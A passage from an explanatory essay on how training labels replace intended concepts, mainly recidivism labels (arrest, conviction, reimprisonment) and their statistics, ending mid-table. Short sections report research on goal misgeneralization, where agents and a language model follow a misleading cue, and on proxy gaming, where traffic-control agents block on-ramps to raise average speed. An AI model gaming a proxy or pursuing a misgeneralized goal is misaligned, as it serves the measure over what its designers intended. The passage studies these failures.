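# How a training label can replace the concept its designers meant: recidivism scores and preference labels

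## From a concept to a training label

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program fits a model to past cases, each paired with a recorded answer called the *label*, and then uses the model to predict the label for new cases. Judges in the United States consult such models to estimate recidivism, a person's return to crime after an arrest or a sentence. Companies that build chatbots use them to estimate which of two responses people would prefer. In both settings, the designers want to judge one thing but have records of another, and the model learns from the records.

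Suppose a man leaves prison in January, breaks into a house in May and takes a laptop. The owner, like many burglary victims, does not call the police. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, which draws on a national survey that asks households about crime, police heard of 41% of burglaries and trespasses and 30% of property crimes overall. Two years after the man's release, a researcher assembling training data finds no new arrest and enters a zero. In the data, he is indistinguishable from someone who found a job and stayed out of trouble. The learning algorithm associates his age, prior arrests and other features with a zero, which lowers the predicted risk of people who resemble him.

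In this story, reoffending is the *intended concept*, which is what the designers want the model to judge. The rule "arrested for a new offence within two years" is an *operationalization*, which turns the concept into something a clerk can record. The zero is the label, and it is a *proxy label* because it stands in for a concept that nobody recorded. COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, uses such a rule, defining recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, point out that this definition omits crimes that don't lead to an arrest and counts false arrests. A rule based on conviction or return to prison would have different omissions. *Substitution* occurs when a model tracks what the label records and departs systematically from the intended concept.

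### What the learning algorithm estimates

Write Y for the intended outcome (1 if the person reoffends, 0 if not), Y′ for the label and X for the features, a notation that Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, also use. Training with squared error means looking for the function f that makes the average of (Y′ − f(X))² as small as possible. That average splits in two:

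E[(Y′ − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y′ | X)] + E[(E[Y′ | X] − f(X))²]

The variance term is the scatter of labels among people with identical features, and no choice of f changes it. Training can only shrink the other term, which reaches zero when f(X) = E[Y′ | X], the expected label. For a yes-or-no arrest label, this is the share of people with those features whose record shows an arrest. Logarithmic loss, the usual choice for such labels, is also minimized by this function. The intended outcome Y is not part of the calculation, so a larger network or a longer training run brings f closer to E[Y′ | X] regardless of what the designers meant the label to measure.

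How much harm this does depends on the label's average error among people with features X, E[Y′ − Y | X] = E[Y′ | X] − E[Y | X]. An average error that is the same for everyone shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged, but one that varies with X can change the ranking.

Differences in how often crimes are reported can easily distort the label. Suppose two released prisoners each have a 40% chance of committing exactly one theft within the *follow-up window*, the period during which new events count. One steals cars, and the other steals bicycles and tools. The Bureau of Justice Statistics put reporting to the police at 75% for motor vehicle theft and 25% for other theft. Suppose, generously, that police arrest the culprit in every reported case and in no others. The expected labels are then 0.30 for the car thief and 0.10 for the other man. Given a feature that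 separates the two, such as the type of their earlier offences, a well-trained model gives the car thief three times the other man's score, even though they are equally likely to reoffend and the arrest records are complete and accurate. If car theft deserves a higher score because it is a more serious crime, then the intended concept is the harm a person will do, and the designers should choose a label for that.

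### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem when they tried to say what their tests measured. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined a *construct* as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". In measurement theory, the construct is the intended concept, and *construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of it. Cronbach and Meehl argued that the question of construct validity arises whenever researchers accept no available criterion as "entirely adequate". For example, the hours since an animal's last meal are easy to record, but a researcher who uses "hunger" to mean the body's need for food will not accept them as equivalent, because they don't reflect how much energy the animal has spent.

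In their hypothetical example, test X correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. As a prediction of sweating, that figure needs no interpretation. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, further evidence becomes relevant, because X might instead measure something else, such as academic ambition. X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, while its correlations with social class and vocational aim are negligible, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. The same distinction applies to risk scores. Arrest records are enough to establish whether a model predicts rearrest, but the risk of reoffending is a construct, and high accuracy on arrests is only one piece of evidence that the model measures it.

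Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, divided the evidence for a measure's validity in two. *Convergent validity* is the measure's agreement with other measures of the same construct, preferably ones that use a different method. *Discriminant validity* is its lack of agreement with measures of constructs from which it should differ. They wanted the methods to differ because two similar procedures can agree for reasons unrelated to the construct. In data from 1934 that they reprinted, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74. The courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Most of what the two sets of ratings had in common seems to have come from the act of rating. Campbell and Fiske therefore used "reliability" for agreement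 between maximally similar methods and "validity" for agreement between maximally different ones.

Jacobs and Wallach brought this framework to machine learning. They argued that researchers in the field tend to treat a construct and its operationalization as the same thing, and so take the label as ground truth. They list seven aspects of construct validity and treat it as a matter of degree, to be argued for with evidence. Their warning about convergent validity applies directly to recidivism. COMPAS scores would probably correlate well with the scores of another tool whose makers also used arrests, and the agreement would give "a false sense of security". In Campbell and Fiske's terms, it would show reliability rather than validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) has since applied the framework to language models that grade other models' answers.

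The arrest-based tools lack a *second measure*, which is evidence about the intended concept that comes from a different process than the training label. According to *Requirement 1*, a standard for criminal risk tools from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies and civil-society groups, a valid tool would need "second sources of truth" to correct its training data. The coalition knew of no tool that had them. Scientists can start with a poor measure and still arrive at a good one. Cronbach and Meehl recall that people first judged temperature by touch, and that the only reason to trust the mercury column at first was its rough agreement with touch. Scientists came to trust it over touch because it also gave steady melting points and a nearly linear relation to gas pressure. This evidence came from outside the original comparison with touch. Predicting further arrests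 gives arrest records no such outside support.

### Telling substitution from other failures

A model can give wrong answers about the intended concept for several reasons, and they need different fixes. We can distinguish most of them by asking whether the error would remain if the label were recorded without mistakes and the data were unlimited. In the burglar's case, it would. A complete and accurate record of every arrest in the country would still show none for him, and data on a million more released prisoners would only make the estimate of the chance of arrest more precise.

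*Label noise* is random error unrelated to the features of the case. Suppose a clerk swaps zeros and ones in 5% of records at random. A person whose chance of a true 1 is 0.60 then has an expected label of 0.59, and a person whose chance is 0.20 has one of 0.23. The scores move slightly closer together but keep their order. If someone checks a sample, an analyst with enough records can estimate the effect of the swaps and undo it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the recorded label Y′ differs from the true label Y only by independent additive noise, extra features in general improve predictions of both. That guarantee fails when the error varies systematically with features of the case, which is what *label bias* means here, although Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use the term for label error in general. In Jacobs and Wallach's example of measuring height, errors from a tape measure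 average out over repeated readings, but errors from dating profiles do not, because men overstate their height more often than women do, and by more.

Random error in a label can be mistaken for a label that measures the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a "value-added" model, which rates teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. Nobody's teaching changes that much in a year. Averaging over many years would reduce this noise, but the average would still be based on test scores, so it would still underrate a teacher whose pupils learn things the tests omit.

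In *goal misgeneralization*, the label is correct, but the model learns to follow a misleading feature that happened to accompany it. The standard demonstrations come from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect a reward, which serves as the label. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game called CoinRun, with a reward for reaching a coin. The reward matched exactly what the designers wanted, but the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found a similar failure in a language model. They gave it ten correct worked examples of evaluating an expression, each with two unknown variables whose values the model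 had to request. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model requested the value of 6.

For this test, "unlimited data" has to mean data that cover every kind of case the model will meet, because unlimited CoinRun levels with the coin always on the right would not help. Such data would remove the CoinRun error. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports a similar remedy. In small grid-worlds, methods that steer training toward the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result resisted the failure better than training on random levels. More variety would not fix the error in the burglar's case, because arrest records from more cities and age groups would still omit crimes that led to no arrest.

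A proxy may also work well until someone optimizes for it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied a traffic simulator in which average speed was a reasonable stand-in for short commutes as long as cars behaved like human drivers. A program that controlled a few of the cars and maximized average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway flowed freely and the blocked cars never arrived. Total commute time was about 25 times worse than under the original human-like driving. Speed differs from commute time however accurately one records it, so the test should apply only to the model as a predictor, on the cases it was built for, before anyone acts to raise the score. At that stage average speed passes reasonably well, while the arrest label fails even though nobody is trying to game it.

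The test can also mislead if we apply it to the name of a column in the data file instead of the rule used to fill it. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) discusses pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood. The devices missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. If the label is "blood oxygen", a record without mistakes would fix the problem, so the remedy is a better instrument. If the label is "what the clip displayed", which is what a hospital's files contain, an accurate record preserves the device's error, and a model trained on it will substitute the displayed reading for the patient's condition. The paper classifies the oximeter error as measurement bias and distinguishes it from a "construct gap", where the label was never meant to record the intended concept. The distinction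 helps in choosing a remedy, but the learning algorithm receives the same kind of skewed label either way.

More data can make the problem worse. Li and colleagues took "earns more than $50,000" as the label in American census records. They then simulated a different intended concept, such as deserving that income, by raising the share of women who qualified to match the men's. As one of the methods they tested acquired more labelled records, its accuracy on the simulated concept fell further behind for women than for men. They also stress that nobody can find label bias by inspecting data alone, because it depends on what the designers want. For example, a sheriff who wants to forecast how many people the county jail will book next year can train on arrests without replacing the intended concept.

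### What "the model's concept" means

We can usefully say that a model trained on arrests has learned the concept of arrest, when its designers meant reoffending, if we are describing its behaviour and not what it understands. Its behaviour here means which cases it ranks high and which features change its score. Similarly, Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires only that a model's behaviour be consistent with one goal and inconsistent with another. The model need not have an internal representation of a goal, or any "desire" to pursue it.

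Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, show how well such a description can predict behaviour. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in a maze, then ran each agent through 276 pairings of objects, 100 times per pairing, and counted which object it reached first. From these counts alone, without examining the network's internals, they fitted a single score per object. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of pairings held back from the fitting. Shape generally counted for more than colour. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, colour counted for more than shape, and an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The reward did not determine which feature would matter in either experiment, so the researchers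 had to present cases in which the trained shape and colour appeared on different objects.

For a recidivism model, the equivalent test is to change the number of prior arrests, or the address, while holding everything else fixed, and measure how much the score changes. The same procedure works on a *reward model*, which scores a language model's answers and is trained on *preference labels* (records of which of two answers a person or an AI judge chose, or of how they rated a single answer). One can lengthen an answer without adding content and check whether the score rises. This doesn't require knowing what concept of helpfulness, if any, the model has learned.

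## What counts as recidivism

The rule "arrested within two years" combines several decisions. The Bureau of Justice Statistics builds its recidivism rates from a starting event, a measure of failure and a follow-up period. Someone also has to choose which people to follow, and whether a missed appointment with a parole officer counts as failure. These choices determine how many people in the training data are labeled 1 and, more importantly for a model, which people are.

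### Whom to follow, and for how long

The follow-up period usually starts at release from prison, but it can also start when a person begins probation or enters a treatment programme. These starting points select very different people. In *Recidivism Reconsidered*, Butts and Schiraldi give the example of a 15% one-year rate among first-time probationers, where the figure for state prisoners would usually exceed 50%. Judges send people with longer records to prison, so the difference doesn't show that probation is three times as effective. Comparing two prison systems raises the same problem. A state that routinely imprisons people with a single prior conviction will probably have a lower rate after release than a state that rarely does, even if its prisons do little to help anyone.

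Even among former prisoners, the rate depends on how researchers draw the sample. Most American figures follow a *release cohort*, everyone who left prison in a given year. Suppose one man leaves prison every year for five years and goes back each time, while five other men leave once each, in different years, and never return. Each year's cohort contains two men, one of whom returns, so the rate is 50% every year. But only one of the six men, or 17%, went back.

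This effect is large in real data. *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022), a National Academies committee report, reprints a comparison from 17 states by William Rhodes and colleagues. After five years, an average of 46% of people in release cohorts had returned to prison, compared with 27% in samples that counted each person once. The committee criticizes journalists and a federal health agency for using cohort figures to describe former prisoners in general.

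The recorded rate also rises with the length of the follow-up window. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 24 States in 2008* (2021) reports that about 66% of the state prisoners studied had a new arrest within three years and 82% within ten. The National Institute of Justice's *Measuring Recidivism* (2008) reports that, among prisoners released in 2005, 47% of those with no arrest in the first three years were arrested in the next six. Many people labeled 0 in a model's training data under a three-year window would therefore be labeled 1 under a nine-year window.

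Two drawbacks of a long window are that the data are old by the time anyone can use them and that some people die before it ends. Durose, Cooper and Snyder's *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 30 States in 2005* reports that 1,595 of the 70,878 people sampled died within five years. Fewer than a tenth of those deaths appeared in the fingerprint-verified records that criminal justice agencies had sent to the FBI. Without a separate search of Social Security death records, most of the dead would have stayed in the data, and those with no new arrest would have been counted as successes. The effect on the overall rate was small, about half a percentage point.

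### Whose decision each event records

The *marker event* is the official event that counts as recidivism. In another version of the May burglary, a neighbour sees the man break into the house and calls the police. An officer decides whether to arrest him. If he is arrested, a prosecutor decides whether to take the case to court, and may offer a lesser charge in exchange for a guilty plea. A judge or jury decides whether he is guilty, and a judge chooses between probation, jail and prison. If he is on parole, his parole officer can also report the arrest as a breach of his conditions, and the parole authority can send him back to prison without a trial for the burglary. The same burglary may or may not make him a recidivist, depending on which of these officials the researcher's records come from.

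Durose and colleagues applied six definitions to the 2005 cohort. Each row below gives the share of people who met that definition within five years of release.

| Marker event | Whose decision it mainly records | Share within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | Police | 76.6% |
| Adjudication (an arrest that goes to a criminal court) | Prosecutor | 60.0% |
| Conviction | Court, often after a plea bargain | 55.4% |
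| New jail or prison sentence | Sentencing judge | 44.9% |
| New prison sentence | Sentencing judge | 28.2% |
| Return to prison for any reason | Sentencing judge, or parole officer and parole authority | 55.1% |

The first five definitions get progressively narrower, since each adds a requirement to the one before it. Return to prison does not fit this sequence, because it also counts people whom a parole authority sent back without a new conviction. Including them roughly doubles the rate, from 28.2% to 55.1%. The comparison is not exact, since the Bureau had data on arrests for 30 states, court outcomes for 29 and returns to prison for 23.

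Agencies tend to count the events they already have on file. Police track rearrests, probation offices track revocations and prison administrators track readmissions, according to *Recidivism* (Das and Butts, 2026), a review from the research centre at John Jay College in New York. A department can therefore settle on a measure of recidivism before anyone has asked what the department wants to know.

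Clerks also record events with the same name, such as arrests, in different ways. When a man on parole commits a burglary, some local police forces record an arrest for burglary, some for a parole violation and some for both. Durose and colleagues could not tell from the files which practice a force had followed. About a quarter of the 2005 cohort had at least one arrest for a probation or parole violation, so a researcher who chooses arrest to avoid technical violations still gets some of them.

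Record-keeping also changes over time. In the twelve states that took part in both of its studies, the Bureau found that the three-year arrest rate, adjusted for age, offence and other characteristics, rose from 66.9% for prisoners released in 1994 to 71.6% for those released in 2005. Over the same decade, states computerized paper files and began reporting more minor offences. When the Bureau counted only arrests for violent crimes, which it expected both sets of files to cover well, the rates were 21.3% and 21.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. More complete records may explain much of the apparent rise, although the Bureau could not measure how much. A model trained on data from both periods would have learned from labels whose meaning had changed.

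### The prisoners released in 2012

The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 34 States in 2012* (2021) followed about 92,100 people for five years, a sample chosen to represent some 408,300 releases. By the end, police had arrested 70.8% of them, courts had convicted 54.4%, and 45.8% had gone back to prison. From the same study, one could fairly report either that seven in ten prisoners reoffend or that most stay out of prison. As in the earlier cohort, the measures cover different sets of states. Conviction data came from 31 of the 34 states and return-to-prison data from only 21, according to the report's first page, reprinted in LexBlog's *BJS releases notable new recidivism data for 2012 released state prisons* (2021).

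The breakdown by group shows that the choice of marker event changes some groups' rates more than others'. That can harm a model that ranks people, whereas raising or lowering everyone's rate together would do little harm.

| Group | Arrest, 1 year | Arrest, 5 years | Conviction, 1 year | Conviction, 5 years | Return to prison, 1 year | Return to prison, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 36.8% | 70.8% | 22.9% | 54.4% | 19.9% | 45.8% |
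| Men | 37.7% | 71.7% | 23.6% | 55.4% | 20.6% | 47.2% |
| Women | 29.6% | 63.1% | 16.6% | 46.5% | 13.8% | 34.0% |
| White | 35.1% | 69.5% | 21.7% | 53.5% | 20.1% | 45.5% |
| Black | 37.8% | 74.0% | 23.5% | 56.7% | 20.1% | 48.0% |
| Hispanic | 38.9% | 66.9% | 24.3% | 51.7% | 19.3% | 42.3% |

After one year, Hispanic people had a higher arrest rate than white people, 38.9% against 35.1%. After five years their rate was lower, 66.9% against 69.5%. The order changed because, among people with no arrest in the first year, about 53% of white people were arrested in the next four years, compared with about 46% of Hispanic people. We can't tell why from these figures. In the 2005 cohort, the Hispanic rate was 6.6 percentage points higher than the white rate after one year and still 2.2 points higher after five.

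Changing which event counts as recidivism can reverse the order of two groups, even when the time window stays the same. In the first year, Hispanic people had more arrests and convictions than white people, but slightly fewer returns to prison. The contrast was greater for Asian and Native Hawaiian people. Their first-year arrest rate of 38.0% was above the white rate, but their return rate of 11.4% was little more than half the white rate. They made up only 0.7% of the cohort, so chance plays a larger part in their figures.

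Over five years, men's recidivism rate was 1.14 times women's when measured by arrest, 1.19 times by conviction and 1.39 times by return to prison. The gap in percentage points also widened, from 8.6 for arrest to 13.2 for return to prison, so the ratio did not grow only because ratios often grow when the underlying percentages shrink. The different sets of states could explain some of this. Men's new offences may also have been more serious, or judges and parole authorities may have treated women more leniently. An analyst cannot decide between these explanations using a training file that contains only the final label.

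Among people aged 65 or over at release, 13.0% had a new conviction within five years and 14.4% had returned to prison. If the figures for different states are comparable, some of these people must have returned to prison without a new conviction.

### What technical violations contain

A *technical violation* is a breach of the conditions of supervision, such as a missed meeting, an unpaid fee or a failed drug test. The breach need not be a crime, which seems a good reason to leave it out of a label for reoffending, but many cases recorded as technical violations began with a suspected crime. John Pfaff, a law professor at Fordham University, calls these "pretextual" violations. The Marshall Project's *At Least 61,000 Nationwide Are in Prison for Minor Parole Violations* (2017) explains that prosecutors often find it easier to have a person's parole revoked than to indict, convict and sentence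 them for the new offence.

Pfaff estimated how common this is from a 2004 survey of people in state prisons. Of those imprisoned for a technical violation, 68.3% said they had first been arrested for a new crime. The National Academies point out that a survey of people in prison on a given day may overstate the share of such cases among people entering prison. Suppose that every month one man arrives for a new crime and stays twelve months, and another arrives for missed appointments and stays three. Half of the arrivals are for a new crime, but on any given day twelve of the fifteen men in prison, or 80%, are there for a new crime.

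Ryken Grattet, Joan Petersilia and Jeffrey Lin avoided that problem by counting violations as they occurred. They examined more than 265,000 in California in 2003 and 2004. Of these, 35% involved noncriminal or purely technical conduct, and the other 65% were alleged breaches of the state's penal code. Serious offences such as robbery, rape and first-degree burglary made up about a tenth of the alleged crimes. A federal study of cases from 2021, cited in the magazine City Journal, found that 34% of technical revocations also involved an arrest for a new crime. The estimates come from different systems and count different things, so they do not establish a single national figure. All are large enough to matter, but they rest on arrests or allegations that no court had tested.

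Excluding technical violations therefore drops many people who probably committed crimes, while including them gives a one to people who missed a meeting. It would be sensible to separate violations that involved a crime from those that didn't, but the records often don't allow it. In the Bureau's annual survey of parole agencies, 11.2% of people leaving parole went to prison or jail without a new sentence and 5.3% went with one. The survey does not collect data on how many of the larger group had committed a new crime.

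Parole officers also differ in whether they report a violation. The National Academies describe research by Danielle Rudes on a California reform that discouraged them from using technical violations except in the worst cases. Officers resisted by working with the police, writing up cases so that revocation looked necessary, and piling up charges. The National Academies also describe research by Turner and colleagues, which found that a structured tool for deciding how to respond to violations had not made officers' decisions more consistent. Two people who behave identically can therefore receive different labels because they have different parole officers.

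### How far the definition can move a conclusion

People who leave prison without supervision have no conditions to breach, so any study that compares them with parolees and counts technical violations gives the parolees an additional way to fail. *How Different Operationalizations of Recidivism Impact Conclusions of Effectiveness of Parole Supervision* (Ostermann, Salerno and Hyatt, 2015) measured the consequences by applying ten definitions of recidivism to 12,132 prisoners released in 2008, some to parole and some unconditionally.

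Besides comparing simple rates, they used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how quickly people fail. In its general form the model is

h(t | x) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t | x) is the rate at which people with features x fail at time t, among those who haven't failed yet, and h₀(t) is a baseline rate shared by everyone. If x₁ is 1 for parolees and 0 for everyone else, then exp(β₁) is the ratio of the parolees' failure rate to everyone else's, with the other features held fixed. A value of 0.8 would mean that parolees fail at a rate 20% lower. The definition of recidivism affects this estimate because it determines who counts as having failed and on what date.

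Ostermann and colleagues found that parole looked effective under some definitions of recidivism and ineffective under others. The result depended mainly on whether they counted technical violations along with rearrests, reconvictions or new prison terms. It also depended on whether the time to failure included the time a court took to process the case. For example, police might arrest two men six months after release. One pleads guilty two months later, and the other is found guilty after ten months. By arrest date, both men fail at six months, but by conviction date, one fails at eight months and the other at sixteen. A study that used conviction dates and a one-year window would therefore record the second man as not having reoffended.

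The choice of measure can also reverse a finding in research on prison itself. In a 2017 study discussed by the National Academies, David Harding and colleagues found that imprisonment had no effect on later reconviction but did affect later reimprisonment. They traced the difference to technical violations. If they had measured only reimprisonment, they might have concluded that prison changes how much crime people commit.

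*Pick a Number* tests how the definition of recidivism affects the measured rate, using Norwegian registers that cover the country's whole population of offenders. Andersen and Skardhamar varied the sample, the marker event and the length of follow-up, and the share of people who counted as reoffenders ranged from 9% to 53%. A national rate therefore means little without its definition. Researchers often describe the Nordic countries as exceptional for combining mild punishment with low recidivism, and the journal version notes that this range could be used to confirm or debunk that reputation. Because the sample and follow-up also varied, the range does not measure the effect of the marker event alone.

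American states define recidivism differently. The CSG Justice Center's *50 States, 1 Goal* (2026), a compilation by a research group that serves state governments, lists nine states with recidivism rates of 20% or less within three years of release. Three of the nine do not use the standard measure, which is reincarceration for any reason. Utah counts only reincarceration for a new crime, Minnesota counts only reconviction, and the entry for Oregon refers to reincarceration for a new felony. Alaska's much higher rate, 57%, includes people in jail. Definitions do not explain every difference, since Delaware reports 50% and Texas 17% under the same one. The Justice Center tracks change within each state and declines to rank the states.

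Trends can also depend on the marker event. In the 19 states included in all three of the Bureau's most recent cohort studies, the five-year arrest rate fell from 77% for people released in 2005 to 71% for those released in 2012. The published five-year rate of return to prison fell further, from 55.1% to 45.8%. Officials' decisions may explain part of that larger fall, because the national share of prison admissions for supervision violations dropped after 2011, when the Supreme Court required California to reduce its prison population. But the return rates come from different sets of states, and the Council on Criminal Justice, a policy research group, warns that differences between the people in the two cohorts may explain some of the drop.

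### False positives and false negatives

Criminologists have long known why it is difficult to choose the most accurate marker event. A label is a *false positive* if it is one for someone who did not reoffend, and a *false negative* if it is zero for someone who did. Using an event from a later stage of the legal process reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

Suppose that 60 of 100 released prisoners commit a new crime. Police arrest 45 of those 60 and 4 of the 40 who did not. The arrest label has 4 false positives and 15 false negatives. Courts then convict 30 of the 45 guilty people who were arrested and 1 of the 4 innocent ones, so the conviction label has 1 false positive and 30 false negatives. Compared with an arrest, a conviction is better evidence that a person committed a new crime, but its absence is worse evidence that they did not.

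Alfred Blumstein and Richard Larson warned about crimes missing from official records in *Problems in Modeling and Measuring Recidivism* (1971). The National Institute of Corrections, a federal agency, cites them for the view that any definition will underestimate the true rate, because these records show only crimes that led to an arrest or conviction. In the example, the recorded rates of 49% and 31% are both below the true rate of 60%. However, the National Academies note that a measure that also counts missed appointments and failed drug tests can overstate how many people committed crimes, so the claim does not hold for every definition.

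An accurate total would not guarantee accurate labels. If police arrested 45 of the guilty and 15 of the innocent, the recorded rate would match the true rate of 60% even though 30 people were mislabelled. Those errors might not matter for planning a budget, but a model learns from the individual records. If the 15 innocent people who were arrested have features in common, the model will learn to give high scores to others like them.

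Michael Maltz, who wrote the standard treatment, *Recidivism* (1984), distinguished all arrests from arrests that lead to a conviction. Maltz argued that researchers who want to count only the second group have to check that each arrest has a conviction on record. Counting this group is a compromise between using arrests and using convictions. It excludes arrests that came to nothing but still uses the arrest date, which is closer to the crime than the conviction date. The Bureau's conviction measure also does this, counting people who "had an arrest within 3 years of release that resulted in a conviction".

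The compromise deals with court delay better than with dropped charges. Guilty people still get a zero if a witness refuses to testify or a prosecutor gives up the case. Delay can also still cause errors. The Bureau collected its records on the 2005 cohort in June 2011, so if a person was released in December 2005 and arrested at the end of the five-year window, the court had only about six months to reach a verdict. Missing records also cause false negatives. The National Academies say that about 30% of arrests in state files have no final outcome, though another figure in the same chapter implies about 18%. At either rate, a researcher who requires a conviction record will treat many people with incomplete files as if the court had cleared them.

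According to the National Academies, nobody knows which error is larger overall, and finding out would take better criminal history data than now exist. They are more confident about serious offences, where people's own accounts tend to agree with official records, than about minor ones such as drug and public order offences. Minor offences make up a large part of these labels. In the 2012 cohort, 54% of people had at least one arrest for a public order offence, a category that includes disorderly conduct, failure to appear in court and parole violations, while 28% had at least one for a violent offence.

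The right balance also depends on the consequences of a mistake. If a false positive may keep someone in jail before trial, there is a good case for counting only convictions. A researcher looking for early signs that a treatment programme has failed may prefer to count arrests, and accept that some of them will be mistaken.

### One definition or several

The main argument for a uniform definition is that it makes rates comparable. A governor who wants to learn from a neighbouring state needs to know that its lower rate reflects something the state did, and a legislature that changes its definition can no longer tell whether recidivism has fallen. A rough standard already exists. According to the CSG Justice Center, 36 states follow the people released each year for three years and count a return to state prison for any reason.

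A common name for the measure would not make states' figures comparable, however. If two states both report returns for technical violations, but only one can separate missed appointments from new crimes, their figures count different things. For this reason, the National Academies committee is less concerned with which measures states choose than with how they define the underlying entries, such as an arrest or a violation. It wants clearer standards for those entries and more than one measure built from them.

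One argument for using several measures is that people use recidivism figures for different purposes. A prison department forecasting how many beds it will need should count every return, including those for missed appointments, because each returning person will need a bed. The same label would be a poor guide for a judge who wanted to know whether a defendant will commit another crime. Comparing measures can also be informative, as in Harding's study, where the difference between the reconviction and reimprisonment results pointed to technical violations.

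These positions are compatible as long as agencies standardize the entries and publish more than one rate. The National Academies recommend that writers stop referring to "the recidivism rate" and name the event each time. They also call for measures of how serious and how frequent new offences are, because a yes-or-no outcome treats a robbery and a minor misdemeanour alike. A statistical agency can print six rates in one table, but someone training a model to produce a single score must pick one label or decide how to combine several. Whether that choice changes what the model learns depends on how the features relate to each label.

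Das and Butts doubt that any selection of official events is enough. They recommend tracking *desistance*, the gradual process by which people stop offending, alongside recidivism. A former armed robber who commits one misdemeanour may be making progress, but a yes-or-no measure records only failure. They would also collect evidence on housing, employment and community life. They recognize that this requires identifiable records from many agencies that rarely share them, and that sharing those records with the justice system could create legal risks.

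Their proposal would give a fuller account of whether a programme helped people, but it would do less to improve a label for reoffending. A steady job is different from not committing crimes, and researchers who use police files to track a decline in the number or seriousness of a person's offences are still measuring arrests. The National Academies conclude that, for measuring what people actually did, "all sources of data and measures fall short", including interviews in which people report their own crimes.

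## Whether a different definition yields a different model

In most recidivism data, a conviction counts only if it follows a recorded arrest. The chance of a conviction for someone with features X is therefore a product:

P(conviction | X) = P(arrest | X) × P(conviction | arrest, X)

The last factor is the share of arrests that end in conviction among people with those features. If this share is one half for everyone, a model trained on convictions gives each person half the score that a model trained on arrests would give, which changes only the overall rate.

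If the share varies with X, the model's weights change too. For instance, if courts convict a larger share of arrested people who have already spent time in custody, a model trained on convictions would give custody more weight. If the share varies enough, the ranking of people also changes. Suppose one man has a 50% chance of arrest and another has a 40% chance. Courts convict 60% of arrested people who resemble the first man and 80% of those who resemble the second. Their chances of conviction are then 30% and 32%, so the second man is more likely to be convicted even though he is less likely to be arrested.

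Two labels can thus differ in their overall rate, in the weights that models trained on them give to predictors, or in how those models rank people. Only a change in the relative weights or the ranking alters the model's concept, in the behavioural sense of which features move its score and which people it scores highly. Doubling every weight spreads the scores out but leaves the ranking unchanged. Even a change in relative weights may leave most people in the same order. For example, if the people with the most prior arrests have also spent the longest in custody, shifting weight from arrests to custody changes the rank of few of them.

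Changing the length of the follow-up window seems mainly to affect the measured rate of reoffending. In *A Two-State Examination of Varied Measurement Strategies for Juvenile Reoffending*, Siennick, Casey and colleagues (2023) analysed 104,354 completed periods of youth supervision in Florida. Lengthening the window from six months to two years raised the share with a new conviction, or its juvenile equivalent, from 13% to 29%. But when they compared the weights of individual risk factors across windows of 6, 12 and 24 months, only 19% of the comparisons showed a significant difference. Changing which event counts as reoffending affects the weights more, although researchers disagree about how much this matters.

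### One group of juveniles, three dates

The clearest evidence that the marker event matters comes from American juvenile courts, where a *referral* corresponds roughly to an arrest and an *adjudication* to a conviction. In *Comparing Official Measures of Recidivism in Juvenile Justice*, Caudill and Trulson (2023) followed 10,830 juveniles in a large southern state who had gone on probation after a felony referral between 2001 and 2004. Over the next two years, about 64% had a recorded date for a new offence, 63% were referred for one and 24% had a new adjudication.

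They then used the same 20 predictors to model the time to each date. Their survival model was related to the Cox model but more flexible, and its coefficients can be read the same way.

No coefficient differed significantly between the offence and referral models. Seven differed significantly between the adjudication model and both of the others: those for Hispanic ethnicity, emotional abuse, a single-parent home, depression or anxiety, suicidal thoughts, prior referrals, and days in detention for the original offence. The table gives three of them.

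| Predictor | New offence | New referral | New adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each prior referral | 0.138 | 0.141 | 0.074 |
| Each day in detention | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Each point on a depression and anxiety scale | −0.011 | −0.011 | 0.029 |

Each prior referral is associated with a 15% higher rate of new offences but only an 8% higher rate of adjudication. Detention and depression both predict adjudication but have no detectable relation to new offences or referrals. The evidence that detention predicts adjudication is strong, while the coefficient for depression is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

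These differences are large enough to reverse a ranking. Take two youths who are alike in every other recorded respect. Youth A has three prior referrals and spent no time in detention. Youth B has no prior referrals and spent 90 days in detention. Multiplying each feature by its coefficient gives their scores:

| | Offence model | Adjudication model |
|---|---|---|
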